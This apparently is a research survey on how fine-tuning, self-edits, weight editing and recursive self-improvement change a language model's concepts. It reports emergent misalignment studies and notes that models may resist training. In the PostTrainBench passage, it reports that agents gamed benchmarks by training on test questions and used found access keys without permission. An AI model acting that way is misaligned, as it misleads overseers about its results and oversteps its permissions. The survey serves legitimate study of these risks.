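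These results count against the idea that a single switch can make any model evil. They are less of a problem for the view that persona features are involved, since fine-tuning might strengthen a persona mainly for prompts that resemble the training data. They also suggest that a developer could predict some side effects before training, though these depend on details that might seem irrelevant. When Li and colleagues changed only the format of the training data, for example by turning medical advice into code with the same content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5 percent.

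### Large differences between models

The original experiment doesn't work on every model. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of data and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data. If a model showed a behavior at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterward, its shift was

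Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

For example, a rise from 20 to 60 percent gives a shift of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may explain part of its score. The method may have had little effect on Qwen because it left much of that model's unusual architecture unchanged.

The models trained on insecure code averaged 0 percent misaligned answers on the eight questions from the original research, but their rate of discrimination still shifted by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. A developer who checked only one score could therefore miss much of what training had changed.

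Reversing the damage may also be harder than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment of a GPT-4o trained on insecure code. Correct health advice reduced the misalignment nearly as much, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than the secure examples did. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but most of the apparently rapid repair disappeared once they controlled for differences in reply length.

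### Rewriting a representation or using it more

If persona features explain emergent misalignment, fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behavior by strengthening representations the model already has. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from changing the representations themselves. The paper identifies the region of activation space that a model occupies when it shows a behavior such as sycophancy, which is agreeing with whatever the user believes. Training rewrites the behavior's representation if it moves or reshapes that region. Training reweights the representation if the region stays much the same but either the model enters it more or less often or the region's effect on the output changes.

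In experiments on sycophancy and a tendency to repeat text, supervised fine-tuning mostly rewrote the model's representations, while reinforcement learning mostly reweighted them. Reweighting resembles engaging a concept, except that the change lasts. Rewriting is closer to revising a concept, although a representation's direction can change without changing what it represents.

Other comparisons have found similar results. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained copies of two Qwen models on the same data, some with supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning. With both methods, most features were about as important after training as before. But supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialized features, while reinforcement learning made fewer and more gradual changes. Both methods raised the larger model's score on a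 set of math problems from 40 to around 70 percent. On a test of common sense, supervised fine-tuning lowered its score from 77.6 to 30.1 percent, while reinforcement learning lowered it only to 76.1.

The two-answer example suggests one reason. Examples written by someone else can push a model hard toward replies it would almost never give, and it may need new representations to produce them. Rewards mostly strengthen replies that the model already gives fairly often, and it has suitable representations for those. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) fits this explanation, since it finds that supervised fine-tuning reorganizes a network heavily only when the new task puts strong pressure on it.

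The changes can be concentrated in a few features. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) followed a model's features through 13 stages of training and found that roughly ten features accounted for much of the change. The changes were larger in late layers, and the features that became stronger mostly concerned formatting and the steps of reasoning. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning shifted several concept directions related to alignment but left others, such as the one for stereotypes, fairly stable. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers largely preserved all of these directions.

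Much of what a model represents also seems to survive the training that turns it into an assistant. *SharedSAE* (2026) took features learned from models without this training and used them to describe the activations of the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B. They described these activations as accurately as features learned from the chat model itself. The result covers only one small model, and a model can keep a feature but draw different inferences from it.

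The contrast between the two methods is a tendency and may not hold for every task. *Capsule Lens* (2026) describes existing views of how they work as seemingly contradictory. Preserving representations doesn't prevent broad side effects, since reinforcement learning also made o3-mini misaligned. Developers can specify what a model should write without specifying how the model will produce it. In *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026), two models learned identical target replies, and only the relation between the replies and cues in the prompts differed. The changes in the models' later layers came to depend on their earlier layers in different ways. Two models that both learn to call Ceres a planet could likewise have different concepts of a planet.

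### The model's influence on its training

A model nevertheless affects what training does to it. In the two-answer example, the model that already uses the new sense in 20 percent of its replies moves toward it about 16 times as fast as the model that uses it in 1 percent. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues saw something similar when they trained two versions of o3-mini with a grader that rewarded bad answers. The version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the standard one. Safety training made no such difference when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on written examples. They suggest that a model's initial behavior matters more when the model learns from its own replies.

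The starting model also matters in supervised fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to that question would be afterward.

This influence falls short of control. A model's habits can affect how much training changes a concept even if the model has never compared the old concept with the new one. Similarly, a patient's metabolism affects how strongly a drug acts on her, but it doesn't let her choose what the doctor prescribes. Some experiments suggest that models may also deliberately resist changes from training, but it is uncertain how well they could do so.

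A model has more influence when the developer uses it as the grader. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model compares replies according to written principles, and its judgments provide the reward. If one principle is to avoid harm, the grader's concept of harm determines which replies earn a high reward, and training can pass that concept on to the model being trained.

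Such training comes closer to passing the source test, because a different judgment would have led to a different change. But the grader judges only individual replies, not whether its concept of harm is a good one. It also applies whatever standard the developer gives it. In the experiments with o3-mini, the graders were models following written prompts, and the researchers could reward inaccurate answers instead of accurate ones just by changing the prompt. The grader may also be a different model from the one being trained, in which case the model whose concept changes has made no judgment.

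## Self-training and access to the model's own weights

Some newer systems give a model more influence over training than a grader has. The model may write the text it trains on, run training jobs as an agent, or change the numbers in its own weights file.

### Models that write their own training data

Students often learn more from notes in their own words than from rereading a textbook. With this comparison in mind, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model write notes on a text and then trained it on them. They call the notes a self-edit and the method SEAL. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5 7B reads a short passage and lists its implications. The method has two nested loops:

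1. Give the model a passage and have it write five self-edits.
2. In the inner loop, fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each self-edit, together with the passage.
3. Ask each copy questions about the passage without showing it the passage.
4. Keep the self-edit whose copy answered best.
5. In the outer loop, after 50 passages, fine-tune the original model to write self-edits like the ones kept. Then start again with new passages.

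The inner loop changes the information a copy of the model stores about one passage, and the outer loop changes how the model writes self-edits. Zweiger and colleagues tested every self-edit three times, so each round took 750 short training runs and about six hours on two powerful chips.

To keep these runs cheap, they train an adapter and leave the original weights alone. For a weight matrix W, the adapter is a pair of much smaller matrices B and A, and the model then uses

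new W = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, the adapter contains only about 131,000. The dimension they share, here 16, is called the adapter's rank and limits how complicated the change can be.

The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without seeing the passage.

| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
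|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's implications after two rounds of SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone had almost no effect. After two rounds of SEAL, training on the model's own notes worked slightly better than training on notes from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. But how the researchers worded the prompt mattered more than the outer loop. When they asked the model to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing implications, it scored 49.4 percent before SEAL training and 55.6 percent after two rounds.

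Another experiment used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which require inferring a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applying it to a new grid. A small Llama model saw the example pairs and chose how to train on them. For instance, it could add examples made by rotating or flipping the grids, and it could set the learning rate. After practice on 11 puzzles, 72.5 percent of its self-edits for eight new puzzles led to a correct answer, compared with 20 percent without the practice. The model solved none of the eight when it only saw the examples in its context. Settings chosen by people solved all eight, because Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that the model could solve with good settings.

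Applying self-edits for one passage after another gradually lowered accuracy on the earlier passages, although the model did not collapse. The reward did not discourage this decline because it measured only how well each copy of the model answered questions about its own passage.

People still make most of the decisions in SEAL. They choose the passages, the questions, the correct answers, the prompt and the update rule. The model writes its self-edits without seeing its weights, even though whether a self-edit helps depends on them. It learns which kinds of self-edits tend to help, much as a student can develop good study habits without knowing how memory works.

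Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, gave Qwen3 8B more freedom by letting it write its own instructions for producing training text and choose settings such as the learning rate. Without a record of earlier attempts, the model came to favor instructions that asked for metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes, and its accuracy stayed between 26 and 29 percent. In another version, the prompt showed the model the best and worst instructions so far. Accuracy began at 4.4 percent because the model had chosen far too high a learning rate. It rose to 45.1 percent after two rounds, then fell to 36.5 percent. The human-designed rewriting prompt scored 50.3 percent at the start, though its accuracy also fell with repeated training.

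The record began with four instructions written by people, and none of the model's own instructions replaced the best two. By the end, the five instructions the model proposed in each round were nearly identical. Current frontier models are much stronger than Qwen3 8B and might choose better, but the experiment shows that more freedom doesn't automatically lead to better changes.

A model could use the same method to revise a concept such as "planet", by writing text that follows the new definition and spells out its consequences. This might avoid a common failure of direct fact editing, which often leaves a model unable to reason with the inserted fact. Neither experiment tried this, since both taught facts or puzzle rules. The model would also have to derive the consequences with its existing concepts, so any mistakes it made would enter its training data.

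### Weights that change while a network runs

Unlike an ordinary transformer, some networks have fast weights, which change in response to each input. *Memory and attention in deep learning* (2021) traces the idea to a 1987 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut. Fast weights change more slowly than activations but much faster than ordinary weights, so they can serve as a temporary memory. In a version that Jimmy Ba and colleagues published in 2016, a matrix of fast weights A changes at every step t:

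A(t) = λA(t − 1) + η h(t)h(t)ᵀ

Here h(t) is the network's current activation vector, η sets how strongly the matrix stores it, and λ is a number below 1 that makes older memories fade. The product h(t)h(t)ᵀ is a table of the products of every pair of entries in the vector.

Suppose A starts with all zeros, λ is 0.9, η is 0.5 and the first activation is (1, 1). All four entries of A become 0.5. If the network later has only half of this pattern, (1, 0), multiplying it by A gives (0.5, 0.5), which partly restores the missing half. The next update shrinks the stored entries to 0.45 and adds the new activation's contribution.

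Test-time training uses gradient descent instead of this simple storage rule. The ARC experiment, for example, temporarily updated the model's weights for each puzzle. Researchers have also built the procedure into single layers. Such a layer contains a small model, and each new token triggers a gradient step on that model's weights, for example to make it better at reconstructing the token's vector.

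In other designs, one network writes weights for another. A hypernetwork, for example, can read a description of a task and produce an adapter for it in one pass, without a new training run. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022) points out that in most such systems, the network that writes the weights keeps its own weights fixed. A third network could change those, but then its own weights would be fixed, and so on.

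The paper's solution is a single matrix that can change all of its own entries. It follows Jürgen Schmidhuber's work from the early 1990s on a network with special inputs and outputs for reading and changing any of its own weights by number. A matrix with 1,000 rows and columns has a million weights, so 20 binary digits are enough to specify any one of them. Such a network has the access assumed in the reversal argument. However, the 2022 version was evaluated only on standard tests of learning, which don't show whether a network can use this access to improve a concept.

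An automatic update of this kind usually isn't a decision. Ba's rule stores every activation, useful or not, just as Mary's use of "water" came to refer to XYZ because she kept drinking it. The case is less clear for a self-referential network, because its own computation determines the update. Training could in principle produce a network that changes a concept only after the concept has led to errors. That network would be responding to feedback, as a thermostat does. Researchers could test for this by changing only the evidence about how well a concept works and checking whether the update changes too.

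### Agents that train other models

An agent with access to computing power can make many of the decisions that a developer's staff normally make. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one powerful chip to improve a small model that had only been through pretraining. The agents had to find their own data and choose their methods, and each run targeted a single benchmark. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 percent. The starting models scored 7.5 percent, or 18.1 percent with a few worked examples in the prompt, and the official chat versions scored 51.1 percent. On narrow tasks, agents sometimes beat the official versions. One trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89 percent on a test of calling software functions, where Google's own version scored 67 percent.

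Some of the agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished chat model instead of training one, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission.

In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) turned human experience of planning, data preparation and training into explicit workflows. These workflows raised the score of a weaker agent, based on DeepSeek V4 Flash, from 12.1 to 19.6.

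By October 2026, with far more time and equipment, agents had matched an official chat model on average. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with eight powerful chips, worked on Qwen3 4B Base for 104 hours, at a total cost of about $12,000. People told them to raise the model's score on six kinds of task, but not how to do it. The agents raised the average from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the official chat version. On a second set of tests that the agents didn't know about, their model scored 48.2 and the official one 47.9. Despite the similar averages, the agents' model was much better at multi-step action and worse at logic and mathematics.

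The agents could diagnose and fix a fault. One found that its model fell into repetitive loops when it always chose the most likely next token, the method the evaluation used on five of the six tasks. Reinforcement learning had not removed the fault, because the training replies were randomly sampled and rarely looped. The agent changed the procedure so that the model always chose the most likely token in a quarter of the replies. With this change and a new set of training problems, the score rose from 49.7 to 57.3.

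The four agents were less careful about the content of their data. They all settled on the same public collection within an hour. Zhou and colleagues found that the agents caught problems of format, length and difficulty but rarely checked whether the answers were correct, and that one agent's planned filter for answers that looked like noise never ran. This is a serious weakness for revising a concept, because half the borderline cases can be labelled wrongly in a perfectly formatted training set.

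These agents trained other models, so they had no control over their own concepts. But an agent that could run on open weights would need few new skills to train a copy of itself.

### Agents that edit weights directly

An agent can also skip training and calculate new values for the weights. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes this approach as replacing the editing algorithm with a language model that decides what to inspect and what to write. The paper's benchmark uses image-recognition networks and also measures side effects and losses of accuracy on new images.

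*Scalpel and Brush* (2026) points out that an earlier demonstration of a language model editing weights had no comparison with random edits of the same size, so part of the effect might have come from disturbing the network. In the new experiment, an agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had full access to a small model's weights and training data but could run only a limited number of evaluations. The paper compares each of the agent's edits with random edits of the same shape and with an instruction in the prompt.

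*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that an open model with 27 billion weights diagnosed one of its own failures and rewrote the weights that caused it, within a single conversation and without gradients or training. The edit raised the model's accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen. The researchers had fixed the test in advance, so they could not have chosen a favorable one afterward. The improvement requires no special prompt or extra computation per answer.

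In one version of the procedure, the model checks its edit on reserved practice problems before submitting it and can withdraw the edit, leaving the model in use unchanged. This comes closer to passing the source test than anything in SEAL because a bad result can stop the change, although the researchers supply the goal of solving more problems.

In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent that acts in an environment over many steps looked for a direction in its own activations and used it to make a rank-one change to one attention layer. Afterward, it completed more tasks in fewer steps over thousands of new episodes. Of four model sizes, only the one with 27 billion weights found an edit that lasted, which fits the claim in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that the ability emerges with scale.

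The two experiments weaken the objection that a model can't make useful changes to its own weights, but they are weaker evidence that it can revise a concept. The agent's edit changed how its replies began and shortened runs of wasted steps, which is more like breaking a habit than revising a concept such as what counts as a planet. Higher accuracy also doesn't show which representations changed. A model could solve more problems because it stopped ending its attempts too early, without any change to its concepts.

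### Explaining features and changes to weights

To revise a concept by editing its own weights, an agent needs to know what its representations stand for. It can investigate them with the same tools as a human researcher, but it can also be trained to describe them directly. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this for three kinds of question in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*.

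For the first kind, the researchers inserted a feature's vector into the model's input as if it were a token and asked the model which texts activate the feature. If a feature activates on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". After training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own features that were not in the training data. Without training, the best of five attempts per feature averaged 40. Qwen3 8B, trained to explain the same Llama features, scored 70.

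The second kind of question is about the effect of replacing an activation. The researchers ran Qwen3 8B on "Paris is the capital of" and replaced an activation with one from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. For the third kind, it had to predict how removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would affect the answer. The table shows how often each explainer's prediction about Qwen3 8B was completely correct.

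| Explainer | Replaced activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations, but the results for features suggest a more modest interpretation. Llama 3 8B, an earlier model from the same family, described the features of Llama 3.1 8B as well as that model did itself, with a score of 77. The explainer's success seems to depend on its activations resembling those of the model it explains. The explainer also isn't quite explaining itself, since training changes its weights while the model it describes stays fixed. An agent could still use this ability, whatever its source, to predict the effects of an edit.

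Other researchers have trained models to describe changes to weights. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 versions of a model, each with an adapter that gave it a secret topic. One version, for example, talked about basketball whenever a message began with a certain code, and otherwise behaved normally. The researchers then trained a further adapter that makes any of these versions name its own secret topic, using 4,660 versions for training and 100 for testing.

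Qwen3 4B's answers averaged 4.76 on a five-point scale with the additional adapter, compared with 1.21 when the researchers just asked the model what topic it had been trained on. The method also worked when the secret topic depended on an invisible character instead of a code. In another experiment, models trained on invented news stories could summarize the event behind them, and their summaries scored 4.22 on average.

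An adapter trained to name topics was almost useless for summarizing news, and vice versa. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, the adapters got none of 100 codes right for any of five models. They suggest that a model can reveal a hidden behavior just by producing some of it, but would have to run its detection process backward to name the code.

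This difference matters for concepts because a concept's boundary is also a condition on inputs. If the result also holds for concepts, a model might be able to report that a change to its weights affected its concept of a planet, but not which bodies it now counts as planets. It could still find out by classifying many examples, as anyone else could. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapter reads the changed weights or only the activations those weights produce.

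### Why permission to edit is not yet control

Suppose an agent has permission to change its own weights and has concluded that the broader definition of "planet" is better. It then has to direct the change at the right concept. If it trains on text, it can start by using the word, because gradient descent determines which weights to change. But gradient descent might lower the loss by teaching the agent a list of extra planets instead of a new rule. Editing weights directly can be more precise, but the agent must first find the representation and work out which weights produce it.

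The agent also needs to know what else the edit will change. Experts failed to predict that training on insecure code would make a model hostile in unrelated conversations, and an agent that learned about networks from the same literature may do no better. Even after special training, Qwen3 8B correctly predicted only 64 percent of the effects that replacing activations had on a single answer, and a change to the weights can affect every answer. An agent would therefore do better to measure side effects than to predict them, though it can measure only the ones it thinks to test for.

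If a model produces an edited version of itself with no obvious damage, it still has to judge whether the new concept is better. It has to use concepts to make that judgment, and if they include the one it is revising, the judgment may be circular.

The agent in the earlier example sorts 100 complaints about kitchen appliances. Of these, 10 involve a physical injury, 60 involve only lost money or distress, and 30 involve neither. With its broad concept of harm, the agent marks 70 complaints, and with the narrow one it marks 10. If it uses the broad concept to check the narrow one, it finds 60 complaints that should have been marked. If it uses the narrow concept to check the broad one, it finds that the same 60 should not have been marked. Each concept gets a perfect score by its own standard, so whichever version of the agent does the checking, the old or the edited, will favor its own concept.

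A similar problem arises in self-training even when no definition changes. Zweiger and colleagues note that a model that provides its own rewards can improve only as much as its ability to evaluate allows. If its concept of a good proof includes some bad proofs, it will reward itself for writing them.

People face the same difficulty, yet they improve their concepts. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared us to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea and can replace any plank as long as they stand on others. A chemist who adopted Lewis's definition of an acid could judge it by whether it better predicted the behavior of her catalysts, without asking which substances were really acids. To make that judgment, she relied on concepts such as temperature, yield and reaction rate, which the new definition didn't change.

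The agent can do the same by choosing a measure that doesn't mention harm. Suppose the company later recalls three kettles that caught fire, and all the complaints about them are among the 10 that involved injuries. The staff would have had to read 10 complaints to find all three kettles with the narrow concept, and 70 with the broad one. This favors the narrow concept for finding dangerous products, whichever version of the agent does the counting.

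This reply works best for concepts used for a narrow purpose. To decide what should count as harm when treating people, the agent would need other moral concepts, such as fairness and need, and its understanding of these may depend on its concept of harm. Concepts such as evidence and error are harder still, because every test uses them. But people face the same limits when they revise their own concepts, so these limits don't show that a network has less control than a person.

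An AI system has one advantage over Neurath's sailors, who must rebuild their ship at sea. It can copy itself and test changes on the copy. Sotala expected digital minds to improve themselves this way, and SEAL already trains a separate copy for each self-edit. An agent could run the old and new versions on the same thousand cases and examine every disagreement. A person who changes her concept of an acid has no unchanged copy of herself to check for what she has lost.

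The agent can test a copy, but it needs outside evidence to judge the results, such as measurements, known answers or reports from users, because two copies with the same mistaken belief will agree with each other. It also needs enough of this evidence to retest the best candidates, since the top scorer among many often got there partly by luck. The agents in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues retested 23 of their best models, and 19 of them had scored higher on the first test than their average on the retests. The average difference was only 0.4 points, but an agent comparing two versions of a concept might be looking for an effect that small.

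In nearly all the experiments, people have supplied the tests. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions while it still has the passage in its context. The model would then supply more of the judgment, but if it misunderstood the passage, the same error could appear in both the training text and the questions. An agent that can write or change its own tests can also raise its score without improving, as some of the agents that Rank and colleagues studied did by training on the test questions.

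The agent can control the change without writing the tests itself. A chemist uses instruments that other people built and calibrated, but her decision is still her own because she has reasons to trust them and lets the results affect what she decides. An agent could likewise use an evaluation it can't alter, provided it chose the evaluation for its relevance to the concept and would drop the edit if the result was bad.

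If the edited copy passes, the agent's own weights are still unchanged. To use the edit, the agent can overwrite its weights with the copy's or have the copy take over its work. Either way, the system that then uses the new concept is not quite the same one that judged it to be better.

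## Building a successor model

A system that hands its work to an edited copy of itself has already built a kind of successor, and it might also train an entirely new model. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds a better version of itself, which then builds a better one. One ideal system of this kind, which so far exists only in theory, would have nearly full control over its own design, including its concepts. People often assume that any self-improving system would have full control.

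### A machine that proves its changes useful

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

The machine starts with a problem solver, which acts in the world and may be quite poor at it, and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, its environment and its goal. The goal is a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect during the rest of its life. The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

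utility of switching to the new program now > utility of continuing with the current one

When it finds such a proof, the machine runs the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher. The machine only has to prove which utility is higher, without calculating either one. For example, it may be easy to show that making a frequently used subroutine twice as fast is worth the short time the rewrite takes.

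If the machine continues with its current program, it keeps searching for other rewrites, so the right-hand side includes the value of everything it might find later. Suppose a rewrite available today would add 5 points of reward, while waiting would lose 1 point but lead to a rewrite that adds 9. Waiting is worth 8 points, so the inequality is false for today's rewrite, and a machine with true axioms can't prove it. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine carries out is the best choice available to it, given its utility function and axioms.

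A Gödel machine would do very well on the tests for control. It has a complete description of its own code, its proof covers every side effect that matters to its goal, and the proof causes the rewrite. It can replace its utility function, but only if the new one is better according to the old one. This meets the source test, but it also builds in the problem of the two concepts of harm. If the original utility function counts harm in the broad sense, the machine will adopt a narrower sense only if doing so scores better under the broad one.

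Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some good rewrites. In practice, it could prove far fewer rewrites useful than Gödel's theorem allows. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, point out that giving a programming agent more tools may confuse it instead of helping, depending on how its model was trained. *DARWIN* (2026) calls proofs that a rewrite is useful computationally intractable for systems as complex as neural networks. To prove that a broader concept of a planet would be useful, a machine would have to prove how billions of weights will respond to inputs it has never received.

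### Testing changes instead of proving them

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. It keeps an archive of programming agents, which at first contains only one simple agent, and repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few working offspring.
2. Have the parent analyze the logs of its own test runs and propose a new feature.
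3. Have the parent add the feature to its code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The first agent solved 20 percent of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in open-source software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. When the original agent made all the changes, the gains soon leveled off. The archive also mattered, because the line of descent to the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

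The agents learned to view files by line numbers, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a model pick the best one. All these changes were to the code around a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed fixed. When the researchers replaced it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19 percent and the best one 59.5 percent. The improvements work at least as well with different weights, so they can't depend on a revised concept in the original model's weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say that an agent could in principle rewrite its training script and train a new model, but leave this to future work.

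In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure part of the code that agents can edit. Their system did about as well as the original on Polyglot, where its score rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent. It also worked outside programming. When agents had to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper, the score rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a reviewing agent designed by people. Part of the increase came from learning the required answer format, which the first agent always got wrong.

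The paper-reviewing agents come closer to revising a concept than the programming agents do. Early versions told the model to be rigorous, while later ones gave it checklists and explicit criteria for a good paper. But like the narrower definition of "harm" in an agent's notes, these criteria are only text in a prompt. The researchers also kept the evaluations fixed, and say their results don't yet show self-improvement that speeds itself up.

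Other successors change how the search works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) has agents compare several attempts at the same task before changing their code, whereas earlier systems used a single attempt. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), reported scores on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks rose from 56.7 percent for the Huxley-Gödel Machine to 78.3 percent for a later system. The two systems used different language models, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from better self-modification.

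### How much of model development AI systems do

A new model's concepts depend on its training, so to design them, a system would have to take over work that AI companies do. AI agents can already run much of the training process for small models, and companies now use them heavily in developing large ones.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. The scale runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that 26 percent of the work had reached this level in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent had reached at least level 3, where the model does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the measured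 work was fully autonomous.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Anthropic then used its own product, Claude, to investigate how people and models carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model to rate the level of automation.

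In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organization. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once.

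Outside researchers have little independent evidence to check such figures against. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, says that nearly all the useful information comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, add that existing data consist mainly of benchmarks, which may not reflect how much work companies have automated.

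Neither company's figures show who decides what a new model should be like. OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. High-level planning is only a tiny part of its agents' output, but this is a weak measure because an important decision may take only a sentence. As far as these reports show, agents do much of the work of building successors without choosing what concepts those successors should have. The agents could still affect those concepts unintentionally, for example through the training data they write.

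### Whose concepts the successor has

Suppose an agent had all the authority that people now keep, concluded that the broader concept of a planet is better, and trained a new model that uses it. The chemist who adopted Lewis's definition of an acid could likewise teach it to a student from the first day. The student would never have to unlearn the old definition, but the chemist would still sometimes lapse into it.

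Whether the agent has revised its own concept depends partly on what "the agent" refers to. The builder's weights haven't changed, so a conversation that runs on them still uses the old concept. But an agent also includes its software, notes and unfinished tasks. If the new model takes these over, then in a sense the same agent now has a different concept, just as a ship with a new engine is still the same ship. If the developer trains the same assistant character into both models, one could also say the character has changed its mind.

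The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed similar cases involving people in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memories, intentions and traits, and that one person could be continuous with two later people. A builder could fine-tune two copies of itself, one to use the broader concept of a planet and one to keep the astronomers' concept. Both would continue the builder about equally well, but they can't both be identical to it, because they aren't identical to each other. On Parfit's view, we can know how much of the builder continues in each copy without having to decide which copy, if either, is the builder.

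The Darwin Gödel Machine already produces branches like these. An agent that "modifies itself" stays in the archive unchanged, and its modified copy joins it. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, by contrast, overwrites its own program during a single run.

If the change passes the five tests, the builder controls the successor's concept, whether or not the two are the same system. The builder controls its own concept only to the extent that the successor continues it. A successor fine-tuned from the builder's weights probably keeps most of the builder's representations. One trained from random weights shares only the representations that similar data and methods happen to produce in both.

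### Translating between two models

A model can't give its successor a concept by copying a direction from its own activations. Two networks trained from different random weights may represent the same information along different directions, so the direction that represents planets in one could represent something else in the other.

A researcher can translate between the two models by running both on the same sentences, recording an activation x from the builder and y from the successor for each, and looking for a matrix M that makes Mx as close as possible to y. Suppose the builder's planet direction is (1, 0), and its activations are (3, 1) for a sentence about Saturn and (0, 2) for one about bread. The successor's activations for the same sentences are (−1, 3) and (−2, 0). The matrix that turns (a, b) into (−b, a) fits both pairs exactly, and it turns the planet direction into (0, 1).

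The translation can also show where the models differ. If the builder's activation for a sentence about Ceres is (1, 2), the matrix predicts (−2, 1) for the successor, but the successor's actual activation is (−2, 3). Ceres scores 3 on the successor's planet direction, as high as Saturn, but only 1 on the builder's. This comparison works only because the researcher did not use the Ceres sentence to fit the matrix. If the researcher had included many sentences about disputed cases, the matrix would have adjusted to them and the difference would have looked smaller.

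Real models don't translate this neatly. Qwen3 8B did somewhat worse than two Llama models at explaining Llama's features, which suggests that translation is easier between closely related models. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that as models grow larger and better, they become more alike in which inputs they represent as similar. This would help a builder translate the concepts the two models share, but would help least with a concept the builder has deliberately changed.

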